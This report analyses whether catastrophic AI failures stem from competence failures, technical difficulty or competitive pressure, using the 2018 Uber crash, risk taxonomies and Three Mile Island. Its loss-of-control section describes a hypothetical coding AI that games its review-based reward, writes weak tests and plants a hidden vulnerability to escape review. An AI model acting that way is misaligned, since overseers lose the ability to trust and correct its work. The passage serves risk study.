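# Are catastrophic AI failures avoidable through competence, or do they have structural causes?

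## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe was avoidable?

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of people's power to govern themselves. Developers might lose control of AI systems, people might use them as weapons, or a faction might use them to seize and keep power. For all these scenarios, people disagree about the cause. Some think a catastrophe would be somebody's mistake, and that more careful people in the same jobs would have prevented it. Others think careful people would have had much the same result, because their rivals left them little room for caution or because nobody knew how to make the technology safe.

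The dispute is about three possible causes. A competence failure is one that a careful actor with the knowledge and resources of the time would have avoided, such as a skipped test or an ignored warning. Technical difficulty means that no known method would make the system safe, however careful its makers are. Competitive pressure means that an actor would lose money, power or security by being more cautious than its rivals. This pressure is the standard example of a structural cause, a feature of the situation, such as incentives or the design of a system, that keeps the risk high whoever fills the roles.

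### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk long used a simpler division, between accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, dealt with accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from a machine-learning system, for instance when its designers give it the wrong objective. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses AI to do harm.

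Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They use the First World War as an example of a longer causal chain. On one prominent but still disputed interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which turned defensive decisions made under uncertainty into a general war.

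Someone who thinks about misuse asks what would have happened if the malicious person had had other motives or no access to the technology. Someone who thinks about accidents asks what a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have done. Both imagine a change in one agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who propose a structural perspective, start from the assumption that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. They use the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

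They also distinguish two directions of influence. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if AI helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing situations can also shape AI, as when developers competing for customers or funds accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

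### The one-actor and all-actors tests

The contrast between one agent and the whole situation raises two questions about any disaster, past or imagined. The literature has no settled names for them, so this report uses "one-actor test" and "all-actors test".

- One-actor test: would the risk fall much if a single actor became fully careful and nothing else changed?
- All-actors test: would the risk fall much if every actor became fully careful at once?

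If one actor can remove most of the risk by being careful, the cause is a lack of competence. If most of the risk goes away only when everyone is careful, the problem is collective, because no actor can remove it alone. If the risk stays high even when everyone is careful, the cause is either technical difficulty or a social arrangement that care does not change, like the railway timetables of 1914.

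To see how the tests work, suppose that five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the chance drops only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If all five do, it drops to zero. The problem is therefore collective, but only because there are several developers, since none of them is under pressure from the others. Establishing competitive pressure also requires finding out what a cautious actor would have lost.

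Now suppose that even with full care, each developer can reduce its chance only to 4 per cent, because no better method exists. If every developer takes full care, the overall risk is still about 18 per cent. Carelessness therefore accounts for a little more than half of the original 41 per cent, and technical difficulty for the rest. Most real cases will be mixtures like this one, and the tests are better for estimating each cause's share than for assigning a case to a single cause.

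The result of the all-actors test also depends on what "fully careful" includes. If it includes refusing to build anything that nobody can make safe, then fully careful actors would by definition avoid any catastrophe caused by technical difficulty, and the test could not identify that difficulty as a cause. It is more useful to limit "fully careful" to how actors design, test and deploy a system, and to treat a decision never to build it as a separate remedy.

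### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the crash their main example of structural causes. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

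The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which appeared nine months after their article, complicates this account. It found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not detect the coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping required harder braking than Uber permitted, so the software delayed braking for one second, as designed, to give the operator time to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show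 on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

"The emergency brake" was two systems, which Uber had restricted for different reasons. Uber's engineers had limited hard braking by their own software because they were concerned about false alarms. They had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. These technical reasons do not exclude the motives that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, since a car that brakes for false alarms also makes a poor impression, but the NTSB did not mention competition in its statement of probable cause. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's own crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

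The evidence indicates that the risk would have fallen if Uber alone had been careful. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met jaywalkers and trained for them. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, yet it seldom reviewed video from the cameras it had installed to watch them. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives a warning about safety days before the crash. Remedies were also available. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the encounter with its own braking system switched on; the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre reached a compatible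 finding with a real car and a dummy. Recognising pedestrians was hard for any such software in 2018, but the NTSB argued that a careful company would have expected the software to fail and put other protections behind it.

After the crash Uber did much of this by itself. It moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay active, stopped suppressing hard braking, put a second operator back in the car and created a safety department. This is close to a natural experiment for the one-actor test, but not a clean one, because more than Uber's carefulness had changed. A woman had died, the governor of Arizona had suspended the company's testing in the state, and the new caution limited Uber to driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. A comparison with a rival is cleaner in one respect. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a General Motors affiliate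 in the same business, used two people per car when Uber had cut back to one, so market pressure did not compel that cut.

The answer changes if the question is about crashes of this kind rather than this one crash. Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with an operator on board. When the NTSB finished its report, other developers could still lawfully test there as Uber had, so Uber's reform left that part of the risk in place. Pennsylvania had published guidance and offered a voluntary permit. All six developers testing there had obtained one, and all of them put two operators in each car. Under the one-actor test, Herzberg's death therefore counts as "competence", while deaths of this kind as a class count as "collective". For catastrophes, the wider question is usually the one that matters, because nobody knows in advance which developer will be careless.

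### Is "accident" the right word?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that both terms are misleading. "Accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, but the danger he expects is an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. He added in the discussion below the post that a known side effect is not an accident at all. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wants destruction. Krueger thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk to it for a large personal gain. His main complaint is that the pairing leaves no place for such people.

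Several readers understood "accident" differently. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the word invites blame when a company releases a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, as if no person or organisation had been at fault. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, pointed out that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about rhetoric, but still thought that "structural" often describes reality better. He worried that without it people would conclude that developers need only take more care, and would overlook the incentives to take less.

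The Uber investigation shows the same split in how the word "accident" is used. The NTSB issued its findings as a "Highway Accident Report", but the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the event "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable.

Lawyers use a finer scale of fault, which a comment in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knows harm is possible; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know. A competence failure will normally be recklessness or negligence. An accident in the legal sense cannot be a competence failure, because a careful actor with the knowledge of the time would have done the same.

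This helps clarify the disagreement between Krueger and Shah, who are partly answering different questions. The legal scale classifies conduct by what a person knew and wanted, while the one-actor and all-actors tests concern what would have changed the outcome. An executive who knowingly accepts a grave risk because three rivals would otherwise accept it first is reckless, but replacing that executive might not change the outcome. Shah's worry that talking about structure excuses people is fair as a point about language, but we can accept a structural explanation and still blame the people involved.

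### Causes inside causes

Incompetence and pressure can both explain the same failure, because pressure can make carelessness predictable. The NTSB, for example, criticised Uber's removal of the second operator from its self-driving cars as the loss of a layer of protection. But according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change helped the company double the miles it could log with the same pair of drivers. If the unit really was fighting for survival, a manager who gave up that protection for more miles was careless, and an outsider who knew the incentives could have guessed that some manager would do it.

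The one-actor test assumes that the actor is careful, so a yes shows only that care would have prevented the harm. It doesn't show whether a careful person could have got the job, kept it and stayed careful in that situation. Observing many different people in the same position would help settle that. If nearly all of them skipped the same precaution, the position would explain more than the individuals do. Cruise's use of a second operator is one such observation. It counts against the strongest structural reading of the Uber case, though a single practice at a single rival is weak evidence.

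Whether a catastrophe was avoidable also depends on whom one counts as the actor. An engineer at Uber had to take the chief executive's impatience as given, but for the company it was a choice, which it could have reversed without asking any competitor. Much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural in the crash (they mention career pressures as well as market ones) was structural only for the engineer. Competition between companies is different because no company can end it alone, and competition between states is even harder to end.

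Whittlestone concludes that structure is a perspective on any risk, not a separate class of risks, and describes the Uber crash as involving both some incompetence and bad incentives. If so, asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes little sense, although Krueger puts it at "the large majority" and likens the problem to climate change. It is more useful to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk compared with other measures. The two tests are a rough way to estimate this.

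Other work keeps the idea of classes but tries to trace how the causes connect. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) distinguishes antecedent structural causes, antecedent system causes and deleterious feedback loops. It treats misuse and system failures as closer to the harm but dependent on these wider forces. The first two classes roughly match the two directions of influence described above, from society to AI and from AI to society. The third class, feedback loops, is an addition and matters most for nested causes. If competition leads companies to release systems early, and early releases intensify the competition, then an engineer who gives in to that pressure adds to the pressure on the next engineer.

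### What the diagnosis decides

People who disagree about causes will spend money and political effort on different things. If the problem is competence, the remedy is better engineers, safety departments, training and more attentive managers. If it is technical difficulty, the remedy is research, and more staff and stricter procedures will help little until that research succeeds. If it is competitive pressure, the remedy is rules that bind all the competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that within a country legislatures, agencies and courts can supply such rules, and that the usual obstacle is regulators who lack resources and expertise, which is itself a competence problem. No authority can impose such rules on competing countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries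 did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". His reasoning depended on what adversaries did, so more careful American engineers would not have changed it.

Another remedy is not to build the system at all, but people disagree about whether this is feasible. Krueger argued that an agreement never to create AI with human-level general ability would be easier to coordinate around than an agreement to wait until it is safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off such AI forever, and concluded that people would eventually need the technical knowledge to build it safely.

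Mistaking a competence failure for a structural one, or the reverse, leads to the wrong remedy. Rules that bind everyone do little if no one knows what a safe system would look like, and a company that hires excellent safety staff may only lose ground to rivals that do not. After finding a plain competence failure in Tempe, the NTSB addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber, which was to finish building its safety management system. The other five went to the federal regulator, the state of Arizona and the national association of vehicle administrators, and concerned what every developer should have to show before testing on a public road.

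## Which kinds of AI catastrophe are there?

The Uber crash killed one person, and the company could study the failure, change its cars and start again. A catastrophe might leave nobody able to do that. AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, and a cause that matters in one may hardly matter in another.

### How severe is catastrophic?

Definitions of catastrophic risk vary. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, and existential when humanity could never recover from it. Some of their examples don't clearly meet the catastrophic threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those alive, so it qualifies only if people who fell ill are also counted. A cyberattack that cripples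 one nation's financial system could meet the threshold only in India or China, because no other country has enough people.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that train the most capable models, define severe harm in words instead of with a number. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out their safety plan for AI that would match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They limit the plan to "severe harm", meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They call this a very high bar, but readers could disagree about whether a pandemic with a million deaths would meet it.

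A stricter standard counts only permanent outcomes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider three: extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Even a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that it could cause extinction, because people are spread across the world and adapt.

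The definition given at the start counts either mass death or a lasting loss of people's power to govern themselves as a catastrophe. It includes both because counting only deaths would leave out a permanent dictatorship that kills few people, while requiring permanence would leave out a plague that killed a tenth of humanity. The definition doesn't specify how many deaths are "mass". That would be a serious fault in a law, but it matters less when studying causes, because whether a laboratory was careless does not depend on whether the disease it released killed one million people or ten million.

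### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of their developers or of society, and that nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Published definitions emphasise how hard it would be to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by Bengio and colleagues, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the second definition, arguing that it restricts the term to catastrophic cases. But the definition seems too broad for that, because whether a loss of control is a catastrophe also depends on what the systems can do. Some ordinary computer worms, for example, have circulated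 for years because nobody could remove every copy, without causing a catastrophe.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, developers train an AI system to write software. Human programmers review its work, and training rewards the system according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. The system learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. It writes efficient code with weak tests and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The developers are pleased, so they give the system more permissions and watch it less. The system then starts working against the people who are supposed to oversee it, by submitting a change with a hidden vulnerability that lets it put later code into use without any review.

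The example ends with a company full of bad software. To cause a catastrophe, the system would also have to plan over long periods and gather enough resources to resist being shut down. Shah and colleagues thought it very likely that AI systems would learn to plan, and said that gaming imperfect instructions was already very common. They were least sure that training would produce unintended long-term goals, rating this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible because they had not yet observed it.

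According to Computer Weekly's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios. The Singapore agenda, which followed in August, mentions newer research on AI behaviour that undermines human control and on agents that can carry out cyberattacks with little help.

People can also lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back. They might also give up control on purpose, and the Singapore agenda includes deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems under loss of control. Releasing such a system in order to do harm would also be weaponisation.

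### Weaponisation

Weaponisation means that people use AI to build or run tools of mass harm, such as pathogens, cyberattacks or autonomous weapons. The AI may do exactly what its user asks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its discussion with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people, but the cult lacked the means to cause the catastrophe it wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will give the next such group those means.

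In their argument, a group wants to release an engineered disease but has no trained biologist. An AI assistant provides the missing expertise, at first by gathering what scientists have published and later, as models improve, by working out techniques that aren't on the internet. The group makes genetic material on its own machine and so avoids the checks that commercial suppliers run on orders. The disease then spreads faster than any defence. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists identified it.

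Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and they note that the cost of synthesising genes has halved about every 15 months. They argue that if AI assistants gave the necessary skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk would rise by orders of magnitude too. This assumes that would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge, and that the newcomers would be about as likely to attack as today's experts. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours, though these were only computer designs, and someone would still have to make the chemicals.

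Their point about numbers is stronger. If ten research groups each hold a model that could help make a weapon, and nine think it too dangerous to publish, the tenth can still publish it. The least cautious group decides for everyone, and nobody can reverse the decision. As in the earlier example of five independent developers, the risk is collective even without competitive pressure.

### Oppressive use

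Oppressive use is the use of AI to seize power, or to hold it against the will of the people being ruled. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that using AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance could concentrate power irreversibly. Shah and colleagues add that automation makes bad actors less dependent on other people's help.

Those elements could combine as follows. A president whose term is about to end orders an AI system to read the country's messages, officially to find terrorists. The system also identifies people who organise protests, and the police arrest them before the first march. Automated censors suppress news of the arrests, while other programs send each citizen a reassuring account tailored to them. When officials object, the president replaces them with software, and later replaces much of the police and the army too. By the time the president cancels the election, few soldiers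 or clerks remain who could refuse the order.

Nobody loses control of an AI system in this scenario, and few people need to die. It becomes a catastrophe only if the regime lasts. The final steps are the most speculative because they require AI that can do most of the work of a state, while much less capable AI would be enough for the surveillance and censorship.

### Large accidents and wars that nobody chose

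Some dangers fit none of these three descriptions. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. The system has no aim of its own and nobody has misused it. They think such mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm by themselves. Where a few wrong actions could do great damage, people usually have protections against deliberate attack, and these should also stop mistakes. They make two exceptions. An AI doing research might create a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy unready systems because the stakes and the competition are extreme.

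This reasoning is sound for a single failure, but it is weaker when many failures happen together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions may all fail at once if they come to rely on the same models. Programs can also do damage together that none of them would do alone. *TASRA*, by the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage afterwards, but they might not be able to reverse damage to a power grid or a food supply.

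War by escalation is even harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to come under pressure to adopt autonomous weapons and use AI in cyberwarfare, so that an accident could grow into a war before anyone has time to intervene. Elsewhere they use an episode from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to argue that luck, more than wisdom, has so far prevented nuclear war. US warships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact, and both officers whose consent was required agreed to fire its nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Automated forces might leave no time to talk anyone out of an attack.

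In a war of that kind, the weapons would contain AI, but nobody would have set out to cause mass death and no AI system would have disobeyed anyone. Shah and colleagues mention that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This safeguards the final decision but does not slow down the crisis that leads to it.

### How the main classifications divide the risks

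Most published lists do not sort risks by outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues sort them by cause into malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Three of these four categories are close to the causes in dispute. The AI race is competitive pressure. Organisational risks, such as a weak safety culture or suppressed warnings, are mostly competence failures. Rogue AIs, which they call a more technical problem than the others, fall largely under technical difficulty. But "rogue AIs" also names an outcome, so a reader who starts from that heading is likely to think of loss of control as a technical problem, although a rushed release or a careless laboratory could also cause it. Other outcomes are scattered among the remaining headings, with automated warfare under the AI race and engineered pandemics under malicious use.

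Grey and Segerie distinguish more clearly between types of risk and the conditions that amplify them. Their main categories are misuse, misalignment (a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend) and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of economies and governments. They call competitive races, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures amplifiers, which make every other risk more likely and more severe. On this view, terrorism and competition can both help explain the same attack, because competition may have led a company to release a poorly protected model that terrorists then used.

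Critch and Russell sort by responsibility and intent. They borrow the form of a fault tree, a diagram with which safety engineers check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Each question about the people who created the technology either settles the type of harm or leads to the next question:

- If no unified group is mainly accountable for the technology, the type is diffusion of responsibility, as in the flash crash.
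- If a group is accountable but did not expect a major effect on society, the harm is "bigger than expected".
- If it expected a major effect but no substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected".
- If it expected the risk but intended no harm, the type is wilful indifference.
- If it intended harm and did not act for a state, the type is criminal weaponisation.
- If it intended harm and did act for a state, the type is state weaponisation.

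The category of wilful indifference covers people who accept a risk to everyone for their own gain. Krueger found that "accident" and "misuse" leave these people out. In Critch and Russell's illustration, a company's software learns to win users by causing them problems that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot understand the software and finds no fault.

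The tree covers every case by construction, but Critch and Russell concede that this does not make it useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. One weakness is that the tree's questions are about a technology's creators, not its users. If terrorists misuse a commercial model that its makers thought harmless, the answers place the case under "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", yet Critch and Russell discuss repurposed technology under criminal weaponisation. Like the lawyers' scale of fault, the tree also sorts cases by what people knew and intended, not by what would have changed the outcome.

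Shah and colleagues sort AI risks by remedy into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They warn that these areas overlap and leave gaps. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes have no adversary, and the usual methods of safety engineering apply to them. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. This definition is close to the one-actor test. Shah had told Krueger that the word "structural" sounded like an excuse, but he and his colleagues use it here to name a category.

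Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan. Their examples include a gradual transfer of political and economic responsibility to AI, and dictatorships that surveillance makes permanent. They write that no single technical solution is likely to deal with all or most of these risks, and that many need new norms or institutions, which one developer can hardly create. Technical work can still help, because better alignment methods would make it easier for governments to hold models to the rules they agree on. The boundary between structural and technical problems is not firm either. Shah and colleagues call for shared standards even for the risks they do cover, since competition could otherwise produce a race to the bottom on safety.

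Oppressive use of AI is hard to place in this scheme. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which excludes a government that builds its own surveillance system or a developer that helps a faction take power. They class lasting dictatorship as a structural risk, but elsewhere they describe structural harms as ones that no human or AI intends, whereas dictators usually intend to stay in power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate heading for the seizure of power or for war between states. Its three groups are malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (covering the labour market and human autonomy).

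*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed 1,725 risks from 74 documents in its March 2026 version. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of these by cause. The documents attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions, with the rest unclear or due to both. They described 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and did not specify for the remainder. These percentages reflect what people who write about AI have chosen to list. They don't show which cause matters most, because the repository doesn't measure how likely or severe the risks are. The coding also doesn't record whether a human decision came from carelessness or from pressure.

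### Outcomes and causes

A table can separate outcomes from causes. Its entries are claims that have yet to be tested, some taken from the works above and others derived from the definitions of the causes. One entry contradicts the assumption that more skill always means less risk. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI do what its developers want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other techniques could avoid this.

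| Outcome | Competence failure | Technical difficulty | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | Developers skip tests or ignore warnings that would have revealed the danger. | Nobody knows how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers. | Developers hand over authority early because rivals would do so first. |
| Gradual loss of control | Institutions delegate decisions without keeping a way to take them back. | Nobody can tell whether a largely automated economy still serves people. | Organisations that keep people in charge are slower and lose to those that do not. |
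| Weaponisation | Developers leave safeguards weak or let thieves copy a model. | The knowledge that cures a disease also helps to create one, and no safeguard separates the two reliably. | Developers release models before the safeguards are ready, and states build weapons because their adversaries do. |
| Oppressive use | Care may not help, because a well-made, obedient model also serves an oppressor. | No known method makes a model refuse illegitimate orders and obey legitimate ones. | Each faction or state fears that another will use AI to dominate it first. |
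| Accident in a critical system | Operators neglect testing, backup protections or gradual introduction. | Nobody can foresee how many interacting systems will behave. | Operators automate too soon because waiting costs them business. |
| War by escalation | Armed forces deploy poorly tested systems or remove the human veto. | Nobody can predict how opposing automated forces will react to each other. | Each side automates because the slower side expects to lose. |

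## Do competent organisations still have catastrophic accidents?

The table's "competence failure" entries imply that a careful organisation can avoid accidents. Researchers have disputed this since March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1981) called the meltdown a "normal" accident. He meant that such accidents follow from the design of the plants, not that they are frequent. One was bound to happen somewhere eventually, even at the best plants.

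Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators can't foresee. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread between stages that seem unconnected. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack. Steps must follow quickly and in a fixed order, and nothing can replace a part that fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can at least understand what is going wrong.

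Perrow thought accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. No design, machine or operator is perfect, so something will always fail. In a complex system, two or three small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated, and the operators will misread what they see. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before they can work out what is happening. Perrow also doubted that an organisation could meet the conflicting demands that the two properties make on management. Tight coupling calls for central command, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to use their judgement.

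At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The core was overheating, but the operators saw pressure rising in one vessel and cut back the emergency water supply to protect it, as they had been trained to do. Over half of the core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled by itself.

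According to the entry, the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow's more alarming claim was that an accident would eventually have happened even if it had tried hard. If he was right, plants of this kind fail the all-actors test, because the risk stays high even when everyone is careful. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

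### Was Three Mile Island unavoidable?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argued that it was not, and that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident. Perrow's own article contains much of the evidence. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the water. They were lucky that the plant was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at the manufacturer then proposed warning every plant with similar equipment, but the proposal moved between departments for over a year and no warning went out. An engineer at another utility also described almost exactly how such an accident would unfold. His report reached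 the manufacturer eleven months before the meltdown, and the manufacturer took nine months to reply that it had considered these matters.

Perrow answered that such warnings stand out only in retrospect. Utilities sent the nuclear regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and nobody had a reasonable way of analysing them. The manufacturer also had a reason to hesitate, because some of its experts feared that leaving the water on would damage other equipment. It sent out the new instructions after the accident, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer revised them to be closer to the old ones.

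This is a good answer to anyone who thinks somebody should have picked out one report from thousands. It is less convincing about Davis-Besse, where the same kind of valve and the same response by operators had already caused trouble, and the manufacturer's own staff had understood why. Hopkins seems to be right about Three Mile Island, but Perrow could still be right that some other combination of faults would eventually have melted a core somewhere.

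But his theory explains few of the worst disasters. *Accidents, Normal* says that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not system accidents and were all "clearly avoidable". At Bhopal in India, gas from a chemical plant killed at least 4,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby had been different. Preventable accidents kept happening in that industry, and luck limited the deaths.

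In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues further object that Perrow's classification predicts accident rates badly. He listed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flying is very safe, while mining ranks fairly low on his chart and has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed. Leveson and colleagues add that complexity and coupling are properties of a particular design, and that engineers can usually choose a different one. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry, for example, Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. AI developers have similar choices, such as whether to let one AI agent's output trigger another agent's action without a person's approval.

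### Why layers of protection fail together

Organisations usually guard against failure by adding layers of protection. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests: the model's trained refusals, a filter on its answers, and a monitoring program. Suppose also that each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times (0.01³).

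Now suppose that the three share a weakness. Perhaps the developer trained them all on the same examples, and none of them recognises a certain kind of disguised request. If this shared fault disables all three once in 1,000 times, the chance of a complete failure is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about once in 1,000. That is about a thousand times higher than if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too.

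Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. If the shared fault accounts for a tenth of each layer's failures, each layer still fails one time in 100, as it would without the fault. The developer would have to test the layers together, probably thousands of times, and include the right kind of request.

The space shuttle Challenger had a shared fault of this kind. Its booster rockets used pairs of rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first failed. According to Leveson and colleagues, the first seal's failure led to the second's. The spare seal had also given managers the confidence to launch in cold weather. Precautions can also do harm by making a system more complicated. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. The misleading indicator at Three Mile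 Island was also a precaution, which the plant had added after an earlier failure of the valve.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that backup parts protect against random breakdowns but not against design mistakes. They consider it more effective, and usually cheaper, to remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material or separating parts that don't need to interact.

### High-reliability organisations

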